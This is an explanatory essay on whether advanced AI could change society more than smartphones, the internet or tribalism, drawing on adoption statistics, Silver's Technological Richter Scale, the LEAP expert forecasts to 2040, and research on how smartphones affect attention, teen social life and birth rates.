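# Whether AI can transform society more than smartphones, the internet and group identity

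## What is being compared, and what counts as transforming a society

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people ordinarily need intelligence, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or recognising a face. People usually judge how much it will change society by comparing it with something that already has, commonly smartphones or the internet. Another comparison is with group loyalty, often called tribalism, which many observers of politics consider more important than any device. Whether AI could change society more than all of these depends heavily on what one measures.

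"Advanced AI" here means the general-purpose systems of 2026 and their likely successors, which can converse, write software and carry out long tasks. A smartphone is a mobile phone that runs apps and connects to the internet. An internet platform is an online service, such as Facebook or X, where users supply the content and software determines who sees it. Group identity is the human tendency to favour, trust and follow people one sees as part of one's own group. It is not a technology that someone invented and can roll out or switch off, so comparing AI with it works differently from comparing AI with a phone.

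In December 2026 the strongest public AI systems come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, planning and carrying out the steps towards a goal the user sets, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. Methods for making them reliably do what their makers intend are still imperfect. DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* (2026), a running compilation of statistics on internet use, puts the monthly users of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) at 3.24 billion in October 2026, equal to 39 per cent of the world's population, though some people may be counted more than once.

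### Capacity and realised effect

Arguments about AI's importance often confuse capacity with realised effect. Capacity is the change something could bring about under realistic conditions. Realised effect is the change it has brought about so far, compared with a world without it. Smartphones have had nearly two decades to turn capacity into effect, while the chatbots that made generative AI a mass product date from late 2022. An enthusiast who compares what AI might do with what phones have done will disagree with a sceptic who compares only what each has done so far, even if both have their facts right.

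In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) define "transformative" by potential, because nobody can say in advance whether a type of system will bring about a given amount of change. For example, they note that governments with enough money could already watch whole populations, which might permanently strengthen authoritarian states against dissent. Whether this happens depends more on politics than on engineering, so "realistic conditions" has to cover what people will permit and pay for as well as what the technology can do.

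Capacity is also harder to know than realised effect, because every estimate of it contains a forecast. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest on views of history more than on facts about the technology. They sort the parties into "transformationalists", who expect continued development to alter society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. A good part of the quarrel concerns the shape of a curve. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that each technology levels off but that its successor climbs more steeply, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. Theodore Modis, who has fitted S-shaped curves to growth data for much of a career, expects the whole to level off too. It is hard to tell from the middle of a curve who is right. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to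 settle at around 72 per cent; American use has since passed 90 per cent. (Modis had called the figure notional, to be fair.)

Some of the sceptics whose case Fisher and Severini recorded in January 2025 doubted that systems trained on human work could do better than human work. That is difficult to maintain now that AI has settled long-open mathematical problems. The sceptics' point about history holds up better, because nobody can tell from a proof how fast hospitals, courts and schools will reorganise around the AI that found it.

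### Four dimensions of change

"More change" could mean several things, and four matter here. Reach is how many people something affects. Depth is how much of their lives it changes. Speed is how quickly the change comes, and persistence is how hard it is to undo.

Reach is the easiest measure to count, but also the easiest to inflate. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76 per cent of humanity, use the internet, and that 84 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people are online, compared with 32 per cent in low-income ones. Not every mobile phone is a smartphone. In 2025, 4.8 billion people went online with a phone of their own, according to iefimerida's *Στα 4,8 δισ. οι χρήστες του ίντερνετ στο κινητό παγκοσμίως* (2026), a Greek news report. AI can look just as widespread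 if its use is defined loosely enough. DataReportal cites a survey in which 85.2 per cent of online adults used some form of AI, but that includes reading the AI-written summaries that search engines place above their results. People who use AI only in this way add to its reach but hardly at all to its depth. Pacemakers, by contrast, have little reach but great depth, because few people have one and some of those who do would die without it.

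Depth has two parts, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call breadth and extremity. Nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy to an extreme degree but changed cooking, schooling and courtship little. Electricity, which went into nearly everything, is the standard example of a general purpose technology, one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. For media, hours of use give a rough idea of depth. DataReportal estimates that the average internet user spends 34 hours and 16 minutes a week with online media, and 19 hours and 18 minutes on social media and online video, though multitasking inflates the totals. Hours are a poor guide to the depth of AI agents, because their main attraction is that they keep working while the user is away.

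AI does very well on speed of adoption. Generative AI gained 1.2 billion monthly users in the year to October 2026, a rise of 57 per cent, while social media accounts grew by 2.7 per cent. Generative AI is young and social media has nearly run out of new people to sign up, so these figures are weak evidence of which spread faster at the same age. Fast adoption also doesn't guarantee lasting use. The phone game *Pokémon Go* drew crowds of players to parks within days of its release in 2016, but most of the crowds had gone by the winter.

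Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put persistence at the centre of their definition of transformative change. They call a change "practically irreversible" if no group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity meets this test because removing it now would probably kill a vast number of people. Trivial changes can persist too. Typewriter makers patented the QWERTY keyboard in 1878, and it remains the normal layout although many people think it a poor one, but it affects little besides typing. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also consider how broad and how extreme a change is. They call a technology narrowly transformative if it irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons did, and transformative if it irreversibly changes most of life. They reserve a "radical" level for change that alters the long-run trend in measures of human welfare, as only the agricultural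 and industrial revolutions have done.

Group identity fits this scheme oddly. Its reach is complete, since everyone has some of it, and no society has ever got rid of it. But it has no speed of adoption, because it was never introduced the way a technology is.

### Who gets the credit

Smartphones, platforms and AI depend on one another. People use the internet for much of what they do on their phones, and DataReportal reports that 96.1 per cent of internet users go online by phone at least some of the time. Most people reach AI through both. GSMA (2026), the trade body of the mobile industry, warned in September that the world could divide into AI "haves" and "have-nots" unless smartphones became affordable in poorer countries. Platforms also depend on AI, because the software that ranks what their users see is itself a kind of AI, though not the kind that converses and takes on tasks.

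An invented example shows how this affects any ranking. Suppose the internet on desktop computers alone would have changed daily life by 5 units, pocket phones without the internet by 2, and the two together by 12. Removing the phones would then reduce the change by 7 units, and removing the internet instead would reduce it by 10. These losses add up to 17, more than the total change of 12, because 5 of the units depend on having both technologies and are counted in both losses.

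No measurement can determine which technology should be credited with those units. One convention, which game theorists call the Shapley value, splits them evenly, giving the phone 4.5 and the internet 7.5. Another gives them all to whichever technology came later, on the ground that it supplied the missing piece. People usually talk about inventions this way, and it favors AI, which came last and would be credited with everything it does through other people's phones, cables and user accounts. But removing smartphones in 2026 would take away a large part of AI's reach, and a test based on removal would credit that part to the phone.

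The least bad rule is probably to ask how different the world became, or could become, with each technology than without it, given what else was already there. Under this rule, two technologies can each be indispensable to the same change, so their effects can't be added together.

The units of comparison are also uneven. Historians do not agree that any single invention caused the industrial revolution, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think clusters of technologies caused it. They suggest that AI is arguably already a cluster, since it is a shared method that yields language systems, machine vision and robot learning. A cluster has an obvious advantage over a single device such as the smartphone when their effects on society are compared.

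People already favoured their own group in 1890 and in 1990, so group identity cannot by itself explain why a country in 2026 differs from the same country in 1990. It can, however, shape a change that something else started. One possible case comes from Noahpinion's *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime* (2023), an essay by the economist Noah Smith. For most of history, people formed relationships with whoever lived or worked nearby. Online, they can attach themselves to distant people who share their interests or identity. Smith guesses that some recent political strife comes from people no longer having to get along with their neighbours, but he does not test this. If he is right, the wish to belong stayed the same while technology changed whom people belonged with, and the strife depended on both in a way that cannot be divided between them.

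The remark that tribalism matters more than AI could mean two things. It may mean that group loyalties decide what people do with any new tool, in which case tribalism isn't an alternative to AI as a cause of change, since it would shape AI's effects too. Or it may mean that hostility between groups has risen, and that this rise has changed society more than AI will. Because the second claim is about a change, something other than the tribal disposition has to explain why the hostility rose when it did.

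### One person or everyone

To see what smartphones did to society, we have to imagine taking them from everyone, not just from one person. One person without a smartphone misses messages, gets lost and annoys friends. If nobody had one, shops would sell paper maps again, restaurants would go back to printing menus and friends would fix a time and place before leaving the house. The difference comes from network effects, which are changes in what something does to each person because many others use it too.

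Economists have put prices on the gap for two platforms. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, and *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) sets out the results for policymakers. The researchers asked students how much money they would need to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on. To encourage truthful answers, the researchers said they would later draw a random amount for some participants and offer it only if the participant's earlier answer implied acceptance. Users wanted $55 on average to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. Economists would usually take these amounts as what the apps are worth to their users.

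The students then considered a different deal, in which every participating student at their university, themselves included, would switch off together. The average user was now willing to pay $24 for this to happen with TikTok and $6 with Instagram. When non-users were included, the averages rose to $43 and $9.

When others on campus use TikTok, the average user is $55 better off using it too than abstaining alone, but $24 worse off than if nobody on campus used it. Abstaining alone therefore leaves that user $79 worse off than a campus without TikTok would. The $55 that looked like the value of the app is this $79 loss from being left out, minus the $24 by which the app makes its own users worse off. The same calculation for Instagram gives a loss of $53 from being left out.

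The dollar amounts cover only college students over four weeks, with friends at other universities still posting, so they will not carry over to whole societies. The Instagram result is also weak, since fewer than half of its users put a negative value on having it around. Although 60 per cent of TikTok users would pay to be rid of it on campus, only 33 per cent said, when asked directly, that they would prefer a world without it. For comparison, Bursztyn and colleagues also asked about Maps, which has no social side. Only 5 per cent of students preferred a world without it, so the trap belongs to social products, not to apps or phones in general.

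AI seems to resemble Maps in some uses and TikTok in others. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a tap gets the same answer whether or not the neighbours use chatbots, as with Maps. But once employers, teachers and competitors come to expect the output of people who use AI, those who abstain are at a disadvantage that grows with the number of users, as with TikTok. A trial that gives an assistant to one worker and times their work would not measure this disadvantage.

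### When a technology steers a society and when people choose

A student who uses TikTok while wishing it did not exist has chosen freely in one sense but had little choice in another. The same ambiguity is central to an old dispute between technological determinists and social constructivists. Determinists hold that technologies develop largely by their own logic and that society changes in response. Constructivists hold that interests, laws and customs determine what a technology becomes. Scholars mostly use "determinist" as a term of reproach, which is a pity because the moderate versions of the view have considerable merit.

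Both sides can be right at different scales. In one town over ten years, people have many choices. A school can lock phones away, a company can drop a feature, and a legislature can ban an app. Over centuries and across many rival states, fewer options survive. A state that rejects a technology with a large military or economic payoff tends to lose ground to states that accept it, and it eventually copies them or takes orders from them. This results from competition between states and doesn't require the machines to have any will or purpose. For example, a government that declines to build nuclear weapons cannot bring back a world in which the great powers could ignore them.

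On this view, a technology determines the direction of social change when people who abstain from it are worse off and nobody can bind everyone else. People choose the direction when a school, a parliament or a treaty can bind everyone at once, and does so before habits and investments become hard to change. The students in the experiment could not buy a campus without TikTok, however much each would have paid, but their university might have been able to arrange one.

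In 1993, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge was already applying the determinist argument from competition to AI. He argued that the rewards of building superhuman machines were so great that people would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini add that believing AI's transformation of society to be inevitable itself creates pressure to get there before anyone else. The race then seems inevitable to the people in it partly because they all believe it is. This weakens the argument that no other outcome is possible, but each company or government still faces real pressure, and it is hard for rivals to change their beliefs together.

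### How high the earlier technologies set the bar

People who lived through the spread of phones and the internet can easily underrate what these technologies have already done, because they got used to the change gradually. Smith wrote the Noahpinion essay against two economists who, in Smith's view, had underrated it. Tyler Cowen had described a whole lifetime as a period without truly radical technological change. Paul Krugman had compared kitchens, writing that a family in 1957 cooked much as families did in 2011, whereas a family in 1918 had blocks of ice delivered by horse-drawn wagon.

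Smith replies by pointing to changes outside the kitchen. In 1990, people driving to an unfamiliar place worried about getting lost, and for millennia people had used landmarks, road names and directions to avoid it. Satellite positioning and phones have almost eliminated that worry, along with the assurance that nobody knows where you are. A person who wondered what the Matterhorn looked like once had to find an encyclopedia with a picture of it; by 2003 Smith could type the name into an image search. Everyone can now look up know-how that only particular people used to have. More couples now meet through apps than through friends or at work. Things people said at seventeen, which everyone would once have forgotten, can resurface when they are thirty-five.

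Smith's account is one American's recollection, not a measurement, and at least one number in it looks wrong. Smith writes that American adults were spending over six hours a day on social media by 2018, which is more than twice DataReportal's current worldwide average. The six-hour figure probably covers all digital media. Smith's examples do not depend on it.

The essay also makes it hard to rely on a single measure of transformation. Economists tend to look for technological change in productivity, and measured productivity growth has been slow since about 1973. Smith answers that technology may or may not enlarge the economy but always "weirds the world", meaning that it changes what people do all day until their grandparents would find it bizarre. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat a broad rise in productivity as a key indicator that a technology has become transformative. The smartphone's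 effect looks modest on that indicator, although by Smith's account it helped remake human social life. AI may well raise productivity more than phones did, so a comparison based only on productivity would favor AI over rivals whose largest effects lay elsewhere.

Smith republished the essay just after generative AI had upended the software industry, and compared AI with the internet in a new introduction. AI is changing how people think, learn and work, while the internet changed how they deal with one another, which may be the bigger upheaval because humans are social animals. Smith could not decide which had been more wrenching, and noted that AI's effects were only beginning.

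## Scales for ranking technologies and where forecasters place AI

Smith compared AI with the internet intuitively. The grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, the researchers Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, and the statistician Nate Silver have each offered firmer standards for comparison. A panel of several hundred experts has twice used Silver's scale to predict how large AI's impact will be by 2040.

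### A change the size of the industrial revolution

Since 2016 Open Philanthropy has used "transformative AI" to mean AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The foundation found that most people who encountered this definition confused it with the coming "fourth industrial revolution" they had heard about. To show that it meant a much larger change, the foundation charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The measures changed far more after the first industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions, which people usually associate with electricity and computing. AI could therefore change society as much as electricity or the internet did and still not meet the definition.

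Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society. The usual alternative, "human-level AI", means a machine that can do the same range of intellectual work as a person. That is easier to picture, but *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* (Our World in Data, 2022) gives reasons to doubt its usefulness. A machine that matched people at everything would be far better than them at many things, and it would fail in ways no person does. An image generator of the time, for example, drew a horse with five legs. AI might also transform society without ever resembling a human mind. The researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a measurable definition of transformative AI as software that raises the growth of world output to 20–30 per cent a year. The world economy would then double every two and a half to four years, compared with more than twenty years at the roughly 3 per cent growth of recent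 decades.

Open Philanthropy also distinguishes between when a change becomes hard to stop and when people feel its effects. The effects of the industrial revolution may have been almost guaranteed by 1810, though most had yet to happen and steam power was still little used outside some mines and mills. The foundation put the chance of somebody developing transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more, but it did not expect the world to have changed as much by then as it eventually did through industry.

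Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought "comparable to the industrial revolution" was too vague, and proposed their three levels, from narrowly to radically transformative, partly to fix this. They use "radically transformative" for what Open Philanthropy calls "transformative". Their own "transformative" requires only a change like the one electricity or the internal combustion engine brought, and they also list the internet as a general purpose technology. So someone who predicts that AI will be transformative may mean that it will change society as much as the electric motor did, or that it will do what no single invention has clearly done before.

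They argue that AI as it existed when they wrote was already good enough for narrow transformation, since drone swarms could permanently change war. They leave open whether a technology has to pass through the levels in order. Steam power helped set off a change in nearly everything, while nuclear weapons never led directly to broader change. If AI can reach the highest level without passing through the others, its modest effects so far would be weak evidence about how much it can transform society.

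### Silver's ten levels

Silver set out the Technological Richter Scale in *On the Edge* (2024). As with earthquakes on the Richter scale, inventions at each level have ten times the impact of those one level below and are about ten times rarer. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the levels in full and disagrees with several of them.

A level 1 is a half-formed idea, and a level 2 is an idea that stays within a family, such as a better way to brine a chicken. An idea that reaches the patent office is a 3, one that somebody pays for is a 4, and a product that matters in its own category, such as Cool Ranch Doritos, is a 5. Level 6 inventions disrupt a field and have some effect outside it. Post-it notes rate 6.0 and the video recorder 6.8 or 6.9.

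Level 7 covers the leading inventions of a decade, which have a measurable effect on everyday life. Credit cards are a low 7 and social media a high 7. Level 8 covers candidates for technology of the century, such as the car, electricity and the internet. Silver thinks no more than about ten technologies belong at level 9, including fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press. A level 10 technology begins a new epoch for the planet, as AI would if it took the dominant position from humans.

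Mowshowitz objects most to Silver putting blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s. Respondents to Mowshowitz's online polls ranked various technologies in the 6s above it by wide margins, and Mowshowitz moved it down to a low 6 at best. Credit cards looked underrated, because smooth payment matters a great deal. Electricity easily beat the internet and the car in the polls, although Silver puts all three at level 8. The polls show that people see large differences within a single level, but they can't settle questions about history because they sampled only one blogger's followers.

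The numbers also look strange taken literally. A score of 8.0 gives the internet only a hundred times the impact of the Post-it note and about fourteen times that of the video recorder. Hardly anyone would accept ratios that small, so the steps between 6 and 8 are probably larger than tenfold.

### Where nuclear weapons and smartphones go

Silver rates nuclear weapons a 9, alongside agriculture, though he grants that people living under a superpower's protection may not notice them from day to day. He bases the rating on expected value, which weights the size of each possible outcome by its probability. Nuclear weapons were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, so even a moderate chance of that counts for a lot. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who also consider breadth of impact, put nuclear weapons at the lowest level of their scale.

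Both rankings are reasonable, but they use different criteria. Silver ranks the bomb by what it could do, and credit cards and the printing press by what they have already done. Because the scale mixes potential and actual effects, anyone who ranks AI on it has to choose between them. By Silver's reasoning about the bomb, AI would deserve a 9 as soon as it had a serious chance of ending human control, even if that never happened.

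Smartphones are not among the examples that Mowshowitz quotes from Silver, but Mowshowitz calls a 7 reasonable for mobile phones and an 8 plausible. Silver's ratings of related technologies narrow this a little. He gives social media a high 7, and it would be odd to rank smartphones far below that when they carry social media along with maps, cameras and messages. Ranking them far above the internet would also be odd, because it supplies much of what appears on their screens. Somewhere between 7.7 and 8.2 seems right, though on a logarithmic scale that range covers a factor of three.

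The exact placement matters little for a comparison with AI. If smartphones and the internet are both rated 8.0, adding their effects without correcting for shared benefits gives 8.3. Adding social media at 7.9, which counts much of the same change again, brings the total to just under 8.5. A technology that reached level 9 would exceed all three combined. The scale ranks inventions, so it does not cover group identity.

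### What the panel forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys the same people about AI roughly every month. The panel has 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The organisers weight the answers so that each field counts for a quarter. About 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, answer the same questions, as do 1,400 members of the American public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three.

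In the first survey, in the summer of 2025, the institute asked for the probability that AI's "net impact on human society" would fall at each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040. The levels ran from technology of the month to an epoch-defining event. The institute's examples, which differed a little from Silver's, were electricity and the car for level 8; the industrial revolution, agriculture and the wheel for level 9; and the rise of humans for level 10. Since the industrial revolution is at level 9, Open Philanthropy's transformative AI would be a 9 or more on this scale.

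The average expert gave AI a 63 per cent chance of reaching at least level 8 and a 32 per cent chance of at least level 9. The public gave 43 and 22 per cent. The institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and reported the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In this round, experts gave 35 per cent to level 8, 24 per cent to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10. Superforecasters gave 34, 23 and 8.5 per cent.

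The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of people who answered in both 2025 and 2026. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 per cent ended within one level of their first forecast, 15 per cent raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 per cent lowered it by more than one. But the level that superforecasters most often chose as most likely rose from 7 to 8, and the share of experts who thought 8 most likely grew from 38 to 53 per cent.

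The panel gave AI a 35 per cent chance of reaching level 9 or higher within fifteen years. That is a bold forecast, since the institute's label for level 9 was "technology of the millennium". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further in August 2025 and predicted an impact ten times that of the industrial revolution, which is a 10 on the panel's version of the scale.

In 2025 the panel's median expert expected generative AI to assist 18 per cent of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024. The median forecast for the share of adults using AI daily for companionship was 15 per cent by 2030 and 30 per cent by 2040. For white-collar jobs, it was 2 per cent growth between 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8 per cent on the earlier trend. These changes do not seem large enough to mark a new epoch, though the median was not meant to describe one.

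In their written explanations, panelists who chose high levels tended to argue that intelligence is unlike any earlier invention because it can improve itself, and that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Those who chose low levels pointed to bottlenecks in energy, chips and factories, and in slow processes that go unnoticed until everything around them speeds up. One recalled that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics, and that the internet needed decades to change lives. These panelists mostly accepted that AI would become very capable, but doubted that society could absorb it by 2040.

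Mowshowitz's disagreement with the panel is about whether AI could stay at level 9. Writing when GPT-4 was the current model, Mowshowitz argued that an 8.0 was already certain even if AI never improved, and called this sceptical scenario "only internet big". With the improvements Mowshowitz expected, AI would reach about 8.5. Mowshowitz finds it hard to see how it could reach level 9 without soon reaching 10, since a machine able to transform history would probably be able to help build a smarter one. The experts evidently find this easier to imagine, since less than a third of the 35 per cent they gave to the top two levels went to level 10.

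### The likeliest level and the expected impact

The experts give AI a 70 per cent chance of at least matching the internet's level by 2040 and a 35 per cent chance of exceeding it. Based on these forecasts, AI will most likely be roughly as important as the internet.

The expected impact is the average size of the levels, weighted by the probability experts give each one, assuming the internet's level has a size of 1 and each level is ten times the size of the one below.

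| AI's level by 2040 | Experts' probability | Size (internet = 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | 30% | 0.1 or less | 0.03 or less |
| 8 | 35% | 1 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 24% | 10 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 11% | 100 | 11 |
| Total | 100% | | about 14 |

The expected impact is about 14 times that of the internet. Four fifths of this comes from the 11 per cent chance of level 10, and without it the total is under 3 times. The superforecasters' answers give about 11 times, with three quarters of it from level 10.

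In a hundred imaginary societies that match the experts' odds, AI does less than the internet did in 30, about as much in 35, ten times as much in 24 and a hundred times as much in 11. If the internet's impact counts as one unit of change, those last 11 societies experience 1,100 of the roughly 1,378 units, even though any one society would most likely be at level 8. The most likely level matters for guessing what 2040 will look like, while the expected impact bears on how much attention the whole range of possibilities deserves. How to act on a small chance of a very large change is a separate problem.

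The calculation treats every level as a single size, although Silver allows decimals and an 8.5 is three times as large as an 8.0. It assumes that the panelists would put the internet at level 8, as Silver does, though the institute's examples were electricity and the car. It treats the average of many people's probabilities as one person's belief. It also assumes that the panelists were forecasting what AI will actually have done by 2040. If some instead followed Silver's reasoning about nuclear weapons and allowed for possible disasters when they chose a level, multiplying by probability counts those disasters twice.

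A technology's rank doesn't show whether the change is welcome. Silver thinks good and bad outcomes are about equally likely at level 10, and Mowshowitz thinks bad ones are more likely. The institute asks about good and bad outcomes separately. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the institute's forecasters considered rapid progress that adds ten years to life expectancy. Either outcome might count as a 9 or a 10.

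The experts are generally optimistic about AI, except about its effect on relationships. In the spring of 2026, 57.5 per cent of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over twenty years to be positive, compared with 69.8 per cent of superforecasters and 42 per cent of the public. About two thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

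### How much weight the numbers can bear

Silver chose the tenfold step rather than deriving it from data. If each level were only three times the last, the expected impact would fall from fourteen times the internet's to about twice. The comparison with earthquakes could support a larger step, because Silver introduces the Richter scale as a measure of energy, and one point of magnitude means ten times the ground motion but about thirty-two times the energy. Thirty-twofold steps would put the expected impact at around 118 times the internet's. The same expert answers therefore support anything from 2 to 118 times, depending on the step, and no experiment can determine which step is right. The expected impact is larger than the internet's in all three cases, and perhaps that is all one should conclude from the calculation.

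The levels are also loosely defined. The panelists disagree even about where AI stood in 2025, which they could observe directly. Many of those with low forecasts thought it was a 5 or a 6, in effect an extension of the internet. Many with high forecasts thought it had reached level 7, and some argued that rich countries had already reached level 8. Levels 5 and 8 differ by a factor of a thousand on Silver's scale. The word "net" in the question is ambiguous too, since a technology that did enormous good and enormous harm might have a small net impact on one reading and a huge one on another.

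The expected impact depends mostly on one small probability, and small probabilities are hard to elicit. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticised a different question, about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Its slowest option already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and Bouchard argued that this could push every answer upward. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question but said that others, including the one based on Silver's scale, covered a fuller range of possibilities. The Silver question did cover the low end, since its lowest option was a technology no more important than a leading brand of windscreen wiper.

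Bouchard's second example is more worrying for the calculation. In 2023 the same institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 per cent when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike. Murphy attributes this to the difficulty of measuring low probabilities and doesn't take it as a sign that wording generally distorts surveys. But a respondent with no firm view who spread belief evenly over the six levels would give 17 per cent to level 10, so some of the experts' 11 per cent could come from the format. If the right figure were 1 per cent, and the other ten points belonged at level 8, the expected impact would be about 4 instead of 14. But if Mowshowitz is right that a 9 leads quickly to a 10, the whole 35 per cent belongs at level 10 and the expected impact is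 about 35.

Asking several hundred people helps only if their errors differ. *Introducing LEAP* reports 408 comparisons between pairs of expert fields, of which 32 showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. Economists were no more sceptical than people who work in the AI industry. The similarity could mean that the evidence supports one view, or that everyone had read the same news. To avoid recruiting only like-minded people, the organisers asked invited experts to name two people they expected to disagree with and two they expected to agree with.

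The Forecasting Research Institute will not score the forecasts on Silver's scale, because it decided in advance that the question was "inherently subjective" and would not be resolved. On one question that can be checked, the panel seems to have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked how long a software job AI would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of the year, based on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Job length was the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour jobs at the same success rate by 2030, the superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037.

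In 2025 Murphy and colleagues asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics of which only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, even though the question has a definite answer. A quarter of them put the chance above 81 per cent, and another quarter put it below 30 per cent.

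## How smartphones changed daily life

Placing the smartphone near level 8 on Silver's scale relies on a general impression that phones changed everyday life a great deal. Researchers who try to measure the change often start with the activities that phones displace. People would otherwise have spent that time sleeping, being outdoors, watching television or seeing friends, and losing those activities may matter more than anything on the screen. In the best-known version of this argument, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt says that phones have replaced play as the centre of childhood.

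In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) calculate from American time diaries that people aged 15 to 19 spent 141 minutes a day with friends outside work and class in 2003, and 43 minutes in 2024. The drop is large enough that smartphones could have transformed adolescence even if they caused only part of it. But the diaries don't record why people spent less time with friends, and streaming, online games and the pandemic may also have contributed.

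### Two weeks without mobile internet

Noah Castelo and colleagues tried to isolate the phone's effects in a randomised trial, published in 2025 as *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones Improves Sustained Attention, Mental Health, and Subjective Well-Being*. They recruited 467 people to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned some to start at once and others to wait two weeks as a comparison group.

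On average, the block improved mental health, well-being and performance on a test of sustained attention. The gain in attention was about as large as the decline from ten years of ageing. Participants also spent more time socialising in person, exercising and being in nature, which seems to explain part of the improvement.

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *Is the Smartphone Theory of Everything Wrong?*, stresses that more than 90 per cent of participants benefited in at least one way. Chance alone could produce a figure almost as high, because a person whose three scores moved up or down independently and at random would have seven chances in eight of improving on at least one. The average gain over the comparison group is better evidence, but participants knew when the block was on and may have expected to feel better. Many also failed to keep it on for the full fortnight, which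 probably made the measured effect smaller.

The trial shows that displacement occurs and is partly reversible for individuals. It can't show what would happen if everyone's phone went offline, because the participants' friends' phones stayed online.

### A tipping point in teenage social life

*The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) models a peer group's shift from meeting in person to being on the phone. Each teenager chooses between the two, and each option is worth more when others choose it too. Let m be the share of the group on the phone. Meeting in person is worth α(1 − m) + θ, where α is the value of company when everybody else is there and θ is the teenager's own taste for meeting in person. Being on the phone is worth β + δm − p, where β is the value of the device by itself, δ is the extra value when everybody else is on it, and p is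 the price.

As the price falls, the teenagers who care least about meeting in person switch to socializing by phone. Each switch leaves the rest with more people to reach by phone and fewer to meet in the park. If teenagers' desire to do what the others do is strong enough compared with their differences in taste, most keep meeting in person until the price reaches a critical point, and then nearly all of them switch.

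Hudson and Moscoso Boedo illustrate the model with α = 1, β = 1.5 and δ = 2. With tastes centred on zero, adoption rises gradually to about 11 per cent as the price falls to 1.46, then jumps to almost 100 per cent. Just before the jump, a teenager of average taste is 0.62 units better off staying off the phone. Just after it, the same teenager is about 2 units worse off staying off, although neither the teenager nor the phone has changed. The group would move back only if the price rose above 2.54. A parent who confiscates one phone therefore achieves little, because the child's friends are on their phones and no longer meeting in person.

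Many teenage pregnancies are unplanned and follow from unstructured time together, so Hudson and Moscoso Boedo assume that conceptions fall in proportion to in-person time. American time-use diaries show teenagers' in-person socialising falling from 68 minutes a day in 2003 to 38 in 2019, on a narrower definition than Myers and Hooper use for their figure of 141 minutes. Between 2007 and 2024, the American birth rate fell by 71 per cent at ages 15–19 and rose by 9 per cent at ages 35–39. More abortions do not explain the fall in teenage births, because pregnancies among girls aged 15–17 dropped by 70 per cent between 2007 and 2020 and the share ending in abortion hardly changed.

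The break was also international. In 19 high-income countries, the median teenage birth rate was falling by 0.3 per cent a year in 2007 and by 5.7 per cent a year in 2010. Australia had the same break, although it avoided the recession of 2008–2009. In England and Wales, where contraception was already free, the annual fall in conceptions among under-18s grew from 1.3 to 8.9 per cent.

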